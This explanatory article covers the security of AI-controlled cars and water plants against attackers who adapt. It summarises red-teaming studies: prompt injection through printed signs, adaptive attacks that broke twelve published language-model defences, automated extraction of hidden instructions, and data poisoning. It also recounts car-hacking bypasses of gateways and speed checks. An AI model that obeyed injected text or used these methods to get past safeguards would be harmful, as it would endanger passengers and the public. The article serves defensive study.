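# Securing AI-controlled machines and infrastructure against attackers who adapt

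## How an AI-controlled machine can be compromised

An AI-controlled system is a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a treatment plant, in which a learned model perceives, decides or acts, with or without human supervision. An attacker compromises the system by gaining influence over what it senses, decides or does. Computer security developed to protect information, and control engineering to keep machines stable despite noise, wear and weather. An AI-controlled system has the problems of both fields, and its learned model adds another, because an attacker can sometimes mislead the model without breaking into any computer.

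How much that extra problem matters depends on how much of the machine's work AI does. AI does nearly all the driving in a robotaxi. It usually does very little of the work in a town water plant, though attackers target these plants constantly.

### The control loop

Both machines run on a control loop. Sensors measure something physical, a controller compares the measurements with a goal and computes a command, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a brake) carries it out. On the next pass, the sensors register the resulting physical change, which is the feedback. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for industrial loops. When a simple comparison is not enough, the controller's work divides into perception, which turns raw measurements into an estimate of the situation, and planning, which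 picks an action.

The water plant is the simpler case. A sensor measures the level in a storage tank, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) compares it with a set point that an engineer has chosen. A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers. If the level is too low, the PLC starts a pump, then stops it once the reading has risen. Perception here means reading a number, and planning means comparing it with another. Another PLC may only dispense chlorine in precise amounts. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026), Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, compared PLCs to the controller in a home thermostat. A supervisory system, known as SCADA, gathers readings from sites that may be miles apart, shows them to operators on a screen and carries their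 commands back to the PLCs. All of this is operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment.

A robotaxi does much more at each step. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, equips its cars with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser beams) and outside microphones that pick up sirens (*Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo Driver*, Waymo, 2026). *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes how the software uses sensor data to drive the car. A fast component merges the camera, lidar and radar data into a picture of the objects around the car. A slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside lanes that are technically clear. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will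 do and generate possible trajectories for the car. Before the car follows a trajectory, a separate validation layer checks it against physical limits and traffic law. The steering, brakes and motor then move the car, and the sensors measure its changed surroundings.

Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its vision-language model only supplies hints, because it is too slow for real-time control. Fooling that model therefore gives an attacker far less than control of the car, at least in this design. Other designs may differ. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warned about competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" models, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than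 people think* found that the two companies' systems differ less than their rivalry suggests. All of these descriptions come from the companies themselves.

Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how such machines fail, puts the loop into three equations:

$$y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state of the machine and its surroundings at step $k$, $y_k$ is what the sensors measure, $u_k$ is the command, $v_k$ is measurement noise, and $w_k$ is outside disturbance. The controller $\pi$ works from an estimate of the state, $\hat{x}_k$, and a goal or high-level order, $r_k$. Because $\pi$ never receives the true state, an attacker who can distort the estimate can change the controller's actions.

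### Where the AI sits today

Many water plants are not AI-controlled by the definition above. Rapp, Capener and Sowby surveyed a random sample of 49 large US utilities for *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) and found that 12 had used AI in some form. Conventional automation is nearly universal. They put the share of North American water utilities with a SCADA system at 93%. A 2023 figure is old for AI, but the sector does not seem to have moved fast. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) reported, from a survey of 100 professionals, that AI was still almost absent from asset management (the upkeep and replacement of pipes and pumps), though utilities could be using it elsewhere.

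Plants that use AI mostly use it for advice. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, describes predictive models running close to the equipment, where they detect early signs of a failing pump or help operators make decisions. Some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models themselves. Large language models are usually used in the business offices, on data exported from the plant. The agencies think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

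### Four routes of compromise

The routes differ in which part of the loop the attacker gets hold of.

The oldest way to compromise an AI-controlled machine is through the computers and networks around it. An attacker with access to them can change readings or commands in transit, or reprogram the controller. On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers tried to break into at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*. They targeted the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) on pumps and valves, not the office computers. The attack did not require AI, and neither did the utilities' response, which was to shut down the controllers and send staff to run the equipment by hand.

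Cars have a similar problem because many of their control units exchange messages over a shared internal network, the CAN bus, and a basic CAN message carries no proof of who sent it. A device that gets onto the bus can issue a steering or braking command that the receiving unit treats like any other. This is why Bulusu counts CAN among the insecure protocols. Even if the driving model computes the right command, the brakes may receive a different one.

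Robotaxis also communicate with remote staff. Waymo had about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer questions that the car sends, and its software can reject their advice. Only a US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle, the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This limits what an intruder at a remote worker's desk could do, but the intruder could still influence the car by giving bad advice that the software accepts.

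Attackers can compromise a machine through its sensors without tampering with its computers. Bulusu describes an attack on drones in which a sound at the right pitch makes a tiny gyroscope vibrate. The gyroscope then registers a rotation that is not happening, the flight controller corrects for it, and the correction destabilises the drone. Passwords and firewalls don't help, because the software is working as intended and the false information enters as a physical signal through the sensor.

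The instructions that a model receives are a newer target. Prompt injection is text placed where a language model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text might be on a web page that a chatbot reads, or on a sign that a machine sees through its cameras. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested printed signs on vision-language models that were steering drones and vehicles, tuning both the wording and the look of the signs to divert them. The attacks achieved their goal in up to 81.8% of attempts against a driving model in simulation and at least 87% on a small real robotic vehicle. These are best-case figures against research systems, not estimates of the odds against a commercial robotaxi. In terms of the equations, the sign enters the loop as a measurement, $y_k$, but ends up working as an order, $r_k$. Unlike a thermostat, the model can confuse the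 two because it takes in its orders and its surroundings through the same language.

An attacker can also corrupt the model itself, $\pi$, by tampering with its training data or altering its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. CISA and ASD's ACSC list poisoning of training data among the threats that plant owners should plan for. For example, a water utility might train a model on its own records to raise an alarm when a pump behaves strangely. Someone able to edit those records could add enough dangerous readings, marked as normal, that the trained model raises no alarm when such readings occur. The attacker would probably need the network route to reach the records, but removing the attacker from the network would not repair the model.

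Robotaxis depend on data in a similar way, since Waymo retrains its models on what its fleet records and then compresses large models into smaller ones that fit in the car. The company tests each new version in simulation before release. Such tests should catch ordinary bad driving, but it is much harder to say whether they would catch a fault that an attacker had designed to appear only in response to a rare cue.

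### What does not count as compromise

Machines also malfunction without an attacker, as a Waymo car did in Phoenix. It got onto rail tracks and travelled about 30 metres along them, and its passenger got out before the train came, according to Il Messaggero's *Waymo deve ammettere*.

A compromise can be hard to tell from a malfunction. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a test in which a driving model, ordered to drive ahead, passes a billboard that reads "TURN RIGHT". The unprotected model turned right. That turn is a malfunction if an advertiser put up the billboard to sell something and a compromise if someone put it up to misdirect passing cars, but the car's records might look identical in both cases. Investigators face this difficulty in practice. When parts of Clayton County, Georgia, lost water in the summer of 2026, the water authority treated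 a cyberattack as a possible cause, but its spokeswoman told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it was still waiting for findings on what had gone wrong.

The distinction between accidental failure and deliberate attack still matters for defence. Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail and build in a margin, but an attacker picks the moment, repeats whatever worked, and may change method once a safeguard (any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a compromise) hinders the attack.

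Misuse by a machine's rightful owner or user is a separate problem. In January 2026 a burglar left a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo car, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026). The car worked as it would for any passenger, so better protection of its sensors or software would not have prevented the misuse.

Stealing data does not in itself compromise a machine, but it often helps attackers prepare to do so. CISA and ASD's ACSC single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and descriptions of operating sequences as highly valuable to attackers, and these documents stay useful until the plant's layout changes. Gathering operational data in one place to train a model makes such theft more rewarding.

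### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against adversaries. For safety, chemical plants and refineries often have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller that shuts the plant down when readings become dangerous. The shutdown is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, in which it does little harm even if nobody can trust the main controller.

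Safety and security usually support each other, but not always. Many cars unlock their doors automatically after a crash so that rescuers can reach people who may be unconscious. A thief who can make the car register a crash that never happened can use this feature to get in. The designer could require more evidence of a crash before the doors unlock, but each added condition could fail in a real crash and leave someone trapped inside. No setting serves both aims perfectly, and most people would put the driver's life ahead of the car. NIST also puts safety first in industrial plants: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

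Attackers can work out which response a design favors and exploit it. Stopping is usually the safe state for a robotaxi, so an attacker who can trigger false alarms might be able to halt cars at will without gaining control of the steering.

### Why machines are harder to protect than office computers

A company can unplug, wipe and restart an office computer to remove an intruder and lose an afternoon, but doing the same to a machine that is doing physical work can be dangerous. A car at speed has to stop somewhere safe before anyone switches off its controller. Water utilities can fall back on manual operation, as the Minnesota ones did, if they have enough people who still know how. NIST's guide notes that operators of industrial processes often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and that even a reboot may be unacceptable.

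Timing also constrains security, because any check inside the control loop adds delay. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car. Older industrial controllers may not have the memory or computing power to run such checks at all, and many lack encryption or even password protection.

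Operational technology (OT) components also usually stay in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office equipment, according to NIST. Many plants run operating systems that their makers no longer patch. When a patch exists, the supplier and the plant's owner must both test it thoroughly before it is installed, and the plant may then have to prove again that it meets its requirements. Leaving a known weakness in place for months can therefore be reasonable for an operator who has to keep the water running, even though it gives attackers more time to exploit it.

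Robotaxi companies can update their vehicles faster than any water utility could replace the programs on its PLCs. After one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo updated the software of its 3,000 vehicles, Il Messaggero reported. But remote updating also enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can feed something into a system. An attacker who took over the update channel could reach the whole fleet.

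## Attackers who adapt to the safeguard

An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a safeguard works and changes the attack to suit. Natural hazards don't adapt this way, so an engineer can design a dyke by looking up how high the water has risen in the past and building somewhat higher. A saboteur would look for the dyke's lowest stretch, then come back after the repairs to look for the next lowest.

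Accident records are a poorer guide to attacks than they may seem. If a robotaxi fleet has driven millions of miles without dangerously misreading a road sign, its owner has good evidence about ordinary signs but almost none about a sign that someone spent a month designing to mislead that particular car. Probably nobody put up such a sign during those miles.

### When the threat depends on the defence

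Several of the methods that US agencies have used to decide which infrastructure to protect first rest on one formula:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence the damage if it does. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations among these three numbers. Most importantly here, the threat depends on the defence chosen. If a utility puts better locks on one of two pumping stations, that station becomes less vulnerable, but the threat to the other may well rise. An analyst who estimated both threats beforehand and did not update them would miss the change. Cox added that risks computed this way do not add up properly across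 targets, and that ranking targets by score does not tell a defender how best to divide a budget.

Cox's alternative has two levels. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss once the attacker has responded:

$$d^* = \arg\min_d \, L\big(d, a^*(d)\big), \qquad a^*(d) = \arg\max_a \, U(a, d)$$

Here $d$ is a defence, $a$ is an attack, $L$ is the defender's expected loss and $U$ is the attacker's expected gain. If the threat were a flood instead of an attacker, $a^*$ would not depend on $d$, and the problem would reduce to ordinary risk analysis.

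In a follow-up paper, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) showed how badly a forecast of attacks can go wrong when the attacker can read it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, avoid the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, and choose the third. The attacks that the experts thought most likely then have zero probability. A less confident attacker might pick whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would come true.

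Secrecy about the ranking does not solve the problem, as their main example demonstrates. An attacker can afford one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. Since B looks better for the attacker, a conventional analysis would put the whole budget into stopping B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A. The expected deaths are then:

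- Defend heavily against B: $0.6 \times 100{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 180{,}000$
- Defend lightly against both: $0.6 \times 200{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 200{,}000 = 144{,}000$

The defender's probabilities were correct given what the defender knew. The mistake was to forget that the attacker would act on better information later.

Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox were answering, did not accept that this is a difference in kind. They held that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorists as for earthquakes, and that expected loss is a useful first indicator. A variant of the example partly supports them. When the attacker's research can change the odds only slightly, the conventional advice to defend B is right. Accident methods seem to mislead more when the attacker can learn more before acting.

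### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers have long assumed that, in the mathematician Claude Shannon's words, "the enemy knows the system". In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

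The reasons for the principle are mostly practical. Anyone can buy a widely sold device and take it apart, and staff who know the design can take bribes or change jobs. Replacing a design that is already in thousands of machines can take years, compared with minutes for a key. The principle therefore allows secrets if they are few and easy to change, but it counts against a safeguard that fails once someone learns how it works. That objection is fairly strong for operational technology because the equipment stays in service for so long.

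### Measuring a safeguard by its worst case

If the attacker gets to choose the attack, the average attack is of little interest. A safeguard is only as good as its performance against the best attack that someone can afford. Write $\mathrm{ASR}(a, D)$ for the attack success rate of attack $a$ against safeguard $D$, meaning the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack achieves its goal. Let $A_B$ be the set of all attacks possible within a budget $B$ of time, money, access and tries. The worst-case success rate is

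$$R_B(D) = \max_{a \in A_B} \mathrm{ASR}(a, D) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in T} \mathrm{ASR}(a, D), \qquad T \subseteq A_B$$

where $T$ is the fixed list of attacks in some test. A low $R_B$ means a robust safeguard. The inequality holds because $T$ is only part of $A_B$, so a fixed test gives a lower bound on the worst case and never an upper one.

For example, suppose a company tests a filter with five known attacks, 100 tries each, and they succeed 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 times. The average success rate is 1% and the highest is 3%. Then an outside tester studies the filter for a week and finds a sixth attack that succeeds 70 times in 100. The worst-case rate was at least 70% all along. The company's measurements were accurate, but repeating them would only have made the 3% figure more precise, because they didn't include the sixth attack.

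Real tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. The testing firm Gray Swan assembled a benchmark from past attacks and used it to test Opus 5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, as Schneier (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. By September, Gray Swan had refreshed the benchmark, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a newer model reported a 4.8% attack success rate against Opus 5. The test set-up had changed too, so newer attacks may explain only part of the rise.

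The attacker's budget matters as much as the list of attacks tested. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker to extract secrets from a model's hidden instructions. It kept its most promising attempts and rewrote them, ten per round. No defence had failed completely after 25 rounds, but with more rounds every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed, the weakest at round 39 and the strongest at round 277. The failures came with little warning, because the attacker's score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped almost to the maximum in a single round. A tester who stopped at round 200 would have passed two defences that later failed.

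A failed attack is even weaker evidence for a defence when the attacker had no feedback to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against fixed prompt injections, also describes an attempt to break it with an adaptive tool. The tool's score stayed at zero in most runs, so it could not learn which changes improved its attacks, and the paper does not count those runs as evidence for the defence.

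### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of how large the gap can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defences for language models. Attack success against most of these defences had been reported as near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model.

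All the attacks followed the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the model's response, keeping the best candidates and revising them. The loop came in four versions:

- *Gradient attacks* use the model's internal numbers to calculate which words to swap. The team found these unreliable for language and used them on only one defence.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for those that score well.
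- *Search* keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model produce variations on the better ones.
- *Human attackers*, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Success exceeded 90% against most of the defences:

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds reminders or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
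| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adds a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden test on the input | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

The drop in protection is clearest for two prompting defences against injection, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks off parts of the text so that the model can tell what to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools such as email and calendars, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Both defences work by keeping the model's attention on the user's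 task. This did not stop the search attack, because the successful attempts presented the harmful action as a step the task required.

The other defences also failed. Models trained on known attacks had learned to resist those attacks, but new ones posing as system messages got through. The detectors faced texts that looked like routine office notes, and could not have blocked them without also blocking a great many real ones. MELON, which runs the model a second time on a dummy task and compares its actions, depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On one model, the search attack beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. Kerckhoffs would have predicted roughly this result, though secrecy helped even less than one might have guessed.

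Both headline figures varied with the underlying model. The 1% was the best case, and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the fixed attacks beat Spotlighting 28% of the time. The result above 95% did not hold on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting helped by cutting the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The fixed attacks scored 0% on GPT-5 Mini with or without the defence, so anyone relying on them would have concluded that the model needed no protection.

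In 29 scenarios that both humans and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the humans because hundreds of people competed against one run of the program. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most human submissions failed, but a prize competition, like a break-in, needs only one success. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of human submissions succeeded on any model.

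Nasr and colleagues (2025) point back to research on image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after small changes to it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, used variations on simple, well-known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences. Carlini and Tramèr also worked on the 2025 paper with Nasr. Algorithms that needed little compute broke the image defences better than any person could, but skilled people were still better than algorithms at breaking the defences of language models.

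Later tests have also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though by smaller margins. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones on one small model, and 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks on another. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), guards that had nearly eliminated a fixed jailbreak attack still let an adaptive one through about a third of the time, compared with half the time without a guard.

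### Defences that held up better

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out defences that decide what actions to take before reading any untrusted text. In most of the scenarios they chose, injected text could not have changed such a system's plan. They cautioned that these systems suit only a limited range of tasks. The omission still matters because all 12 defences they broke depended at some point on a model judging text correctly.

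*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which a visitor typed a command into a form meant for a name. Programmers beat that attack by changing the structure of database queries so that nothing typed into the form could count as a command, rather than by getting better at spotting suspicious names. Natural language has no grammar that separates orders from information, so the equivalent step is to check each action against fixed rules outside the model before it takes effect.

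Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. An attack written specifically to get round Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the adaptive attack was probably not very good, since it did worse than the fixed ones. Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as a single small test on a weak model, with a stronger kind of attack still untried.

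Deep and colleagues also found one type of safeguard with no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. It was ordinary code that compared each of the model's answers with the hidden instructions and blocked any answer that repeated part of them. Attackers can't persuade such code to ignore a match. But the experimenters counted leaks mainly by looking for exact copies of the secrets, so an answer that revealed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The result is therefore good evidence that the filter blocked what it was designed to block, but weaker evidence that the secrets were safe. Most of the experimenters also work for a company that sells tools for checking such defences.

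*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) goes further and proves that, in its design, untrusted text cannot authorise an action, however the model interprets the text. Adaptive attackers, including one who knew everything about the system, tried twelve times to get an action authorised and failed each time. A softer layer, meant to stop injected text from influencing the model's answers, weakened somewhat. The successful attacks on that layer got the model to do things like translate its answer or write a haiku.

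This division probably applies to machines too. For instance, Waymo's validation layer is separate from the models that propose the car's trajectory, so an attacker who misled those models would still have to get a dangerous movement past it. But the layer would allow a legal turn into the wrong street, because fixed rules block only what their writers thought to prohibit.

Training can also help if the attacker keeps changing throughout it. *WARD* (2026) describes a detector for web-browsing models that learns from successive rounds of attacks aimed at it. The detector kept nearly all of its accuracy under attacks that badly weakened others. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) had less even results. After the attacks had adapted to its new guard, the guard cut their success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% in one category of risk but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in another. Those attackers had three rounds of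 revision, far less than Nasr and colleagues allowed. The people who built these defences also tested them, and they had less reason than outsiders to keep trying to break them.

Results for commercial models are mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the fixed attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against its model Fable 5.1 only 1.0% of the time within 15 tries, and 0.3% in coding tasks. Gray Swan then used a program trained to attack 40 specific coding scenarios, with 200 tries at each. The program succeeded at least once in 38 of them, and on 57% of all attempts. An extra detector cut the success rate across all attempts to 13%, but the program still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a similar attacker succeeded on only 2 of 2,800 attempts.

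In the coding result, all the successful attacks went through an older model, to which another of Anthropic's safeguards hands requests that look like hacking. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although these had not triggered the safeguard and so may have been milder. A measure against one kind of misuse had in effect given the attacker an easier target. The coding and computer-use results fit reasonably well with Schneier's view that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in particular cases.

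### From the laboratory to real attackers

These results may all be correct and still not matter much in practice. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and, in some tests, access to the detector's confidence scores. They said they did not aim to study how hard each defence was to break. A 95% success rate under those conditions does not measure the chance that a real attack will work. Real attackers have limited time, skill and access, and a safeguard that takes an expert a week to beat may stop nearly everyone who would otherwise have tried. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having to block unsophisticated attacks.

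Attacks on machines are also harder to attempt than attacks on chatbots. Someone testing 200 versions of a misleading sign on robotaxis has to show each one to passing cars in the street, and a failed attempt on a water plant may leave traces in its logs. Anthropic makes the same general point about its own tests, noting that real attackers do not know the exact system they face and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Attackers, unlike storms, can also be deterred. In Brown and Cox's example, the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans thoroughly, because there is then a 28% chance that the attacker learns neither will work and gives up.

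A large public competition gives some support to both sides. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 leading models without leaving any sign in the model's final answer. About 3% succeeded, ranging from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least resistant. The contestants knew the conversation and the exact action they had to cause, so the organisers treat these figures as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single attempt. Most contestants failed on most attempts even under these easy conditions, but every model was successfully attacked, and a small number of skilled contestants seem to have had a disproportionate effect on the results.

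That last fact weakens the argument from scarce skill. Attackers do not all need to be experts if one expert can share a finished attack or a tool that finds new ones, and AI is making such tools cheaper. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several families of models. But some attacks fail on other models. Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen but did not work on any of the closed commercial models. When Anthropic took attacks developed against one of its older models and tried them on Fable 5.1 in a web browser, 2.6% of attempts succeeded with the extra safeguards off, and none with them on.

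The strength of the objection therefore depends on how alike the targets are. It is fairly strong for a water plant with an unusual layout, where an attacker may have to repeat much of the work for each new victim. It is much weaker for a fleet of 3,000 cars running the same software, since an attack that works on one car may well work on the rest until the company changes something. It weakens further when the attacker can practise in private. A robotaxi is hard to get hold of, but anyone can buy a used family car or a second-hand PLC and practise attacks on it at home as many times as they like.

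## Car hacking: each safeguard and the way round it

Researchers and thieves have attacked car electronics for more than 20 years, and the unusually good public record shows what tends to happen to a safeguard once people have studied it. Human drivers controlled nearly all these cars, and none of the attacks worked by fooling a camera or a lidar. The attacks are still relevant to AI-controlled cars because their driving commands travel over the same kind of internal network.

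### From a cable to the phone network

In 2010 Koscher and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego, connected to the CAN bus of an ordinary car. Its control units obeyed their messages, and they could apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. Critics replied that anyone who could reach a car's wiring could simply cut the brake lines, and the team accepted this as fair. On that view, the car was safe because an attacker needed physical access to it to reach the bus.

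That protection lasted about a year. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers from the same two universities got onto the bus without direct contact with the car, through mechanics' diagnostic equipment, a doctored CD, the hands-free Bluetooth system and the built-in phone connection. Using the phone connection, they took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both chime with a single command. The car asked callers to prove who they were, but a programming error let a wrong answer through about once in 256 tries, and nothing stopped a caller from trying again.

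Nearly all the flaws lay where one company's code met another's. Each supplier had tested its own part, but the carmaker often had no access to the suppliers' source code and could not easily check the assembled system. Checkoway and colleagues recommended that cars refuse unsolicited connections, make calls rather than answer them, and accept only authenticated software updates. They noted that these measures were not new, and thought carmakers had not adopted them because they had not yet faced much pressure.

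The industry continued to stress that hackers needed physical access to a car. After two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Ford and a Toyota by cable, Toyota replied that it and the rest of the industry concentrated on preventing wireless hacking from outside the vehicle. The pair then set out to take control of a car wirelessly. They compared the wiring of many models on paper and bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, whose radio was connected to both of its internal networks (Valasek and Miller, 2015, *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*). The Jeep also had parking and lane-keeping assistance, which let a computer, and therefore an attacker, turn the steering wheel.

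Two safeguards should have separated the Jeep's controls from the mobile network. The first was a login, but the radio accepted connections from the network without one. The second was a gateway chip, the only component that could send messages to the CAN bus. It delayed the attack but failed because it accepted new software without checking its source. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) wrote that if the chip had made that check, the pair would probably have stopped after showing that they could take over the radio.

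In July 2015 the researchers demonstrated the attack from a house miles away, on a Jeep that a *Wired* reporter was driving. The reporter's account, which Schneier (2015) quoted in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*, describes them cutting the brakes at low speed, so that the car slid into a ditch. The researchers could control the steering only when the Jeep was in reverse.

To fix the flaw, Fiat Chrysler wrote a software update that made the car refuse incoming connections, much as Checkoway and colleagues had advised four years earlier. The company recalled 1.4 million vehicles because owners or dealers had to install the update from a USB stick. The mobile operator Sprint also blocked the route on its network within days but, according to the recall notice quoted in The Register's *Crazy Chrysler security hole* (2015), the block might not cover every vehicle and did not close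 other ways in. An attacker could still reach an unpatched Jeep from close by. PBS pointed out that many cars might never get the update because the recall was voluntary.

### Checks that relied on the network they were guarding

The 2015 attackers could reach the car remotely, but its control units rejected the most dangerous commands above about 5 miles per hour, according to Kaspersky's *How that Jeep was hacked. Again* (2016). The limit came from safety engineering, because diagnostic commands that can turn the wheel are meant for mechanics working on a stationary car.

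In 2016, Miller and Valasek got past the steering unit's check that the car was stationary. The unit relied on speed and engine readings that arrived over the CAN bus, and they forged those readings. A further check shut systems down if messages on the bus contradicted each other, so the pair took the unit that sent the genuine messages offline. Threatpost (2016) reported that they could then make sharp turns at any speed, or apply the parking brake and hold it on. Both checks would have caught an ordinary fault, such as a broken sensor, but they depended on the network that the attackers already controlled.

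This time Miller and Valasek had plugged into the car's diagnostic port. Fiat Chrysler said in a statement carried by TechYes that it had found no new remote way in, and that the Jeep was running an old version of its software. Both points were true, so the 2015 repair had held. According to Techaeris' *If car hacking is in our future, it could be very bad* (2016), Miller and Valasek replied that somebody would sooner or later find another wireless route, and that the weaknesses inside the car would still be there.

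Tesla's response to a similar attack went further. In 2016 Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, reprogrammed the gateway of a Tesla Model S, which also accepted unverified software. Tesla then added code signing, so the gateway installs only software with Tesla's cryptographic signature. This protects against new routes of attack as well as the known one, because an intruder who has taken over the radio still has to get through the gateway. In 2019 Miller could not find out how many other makers had done the same. Miller also wanted cars to detect attacks. The pair had attacked the Jeep hundreds of times, and it had never reported a problem to its maker.

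### Stealing parked cars

Car thieves have been through more rounds of attack and defence than the researchers have. They want to open the doors, start the engine and drive off, not control the car from far away. *SoK: Stealing Cars Since Remote Keyless Entry Introduction* (Bianchi, Brighente and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 35 attacks on electronic car keys since 2005 and 13 defences designed to stop them.

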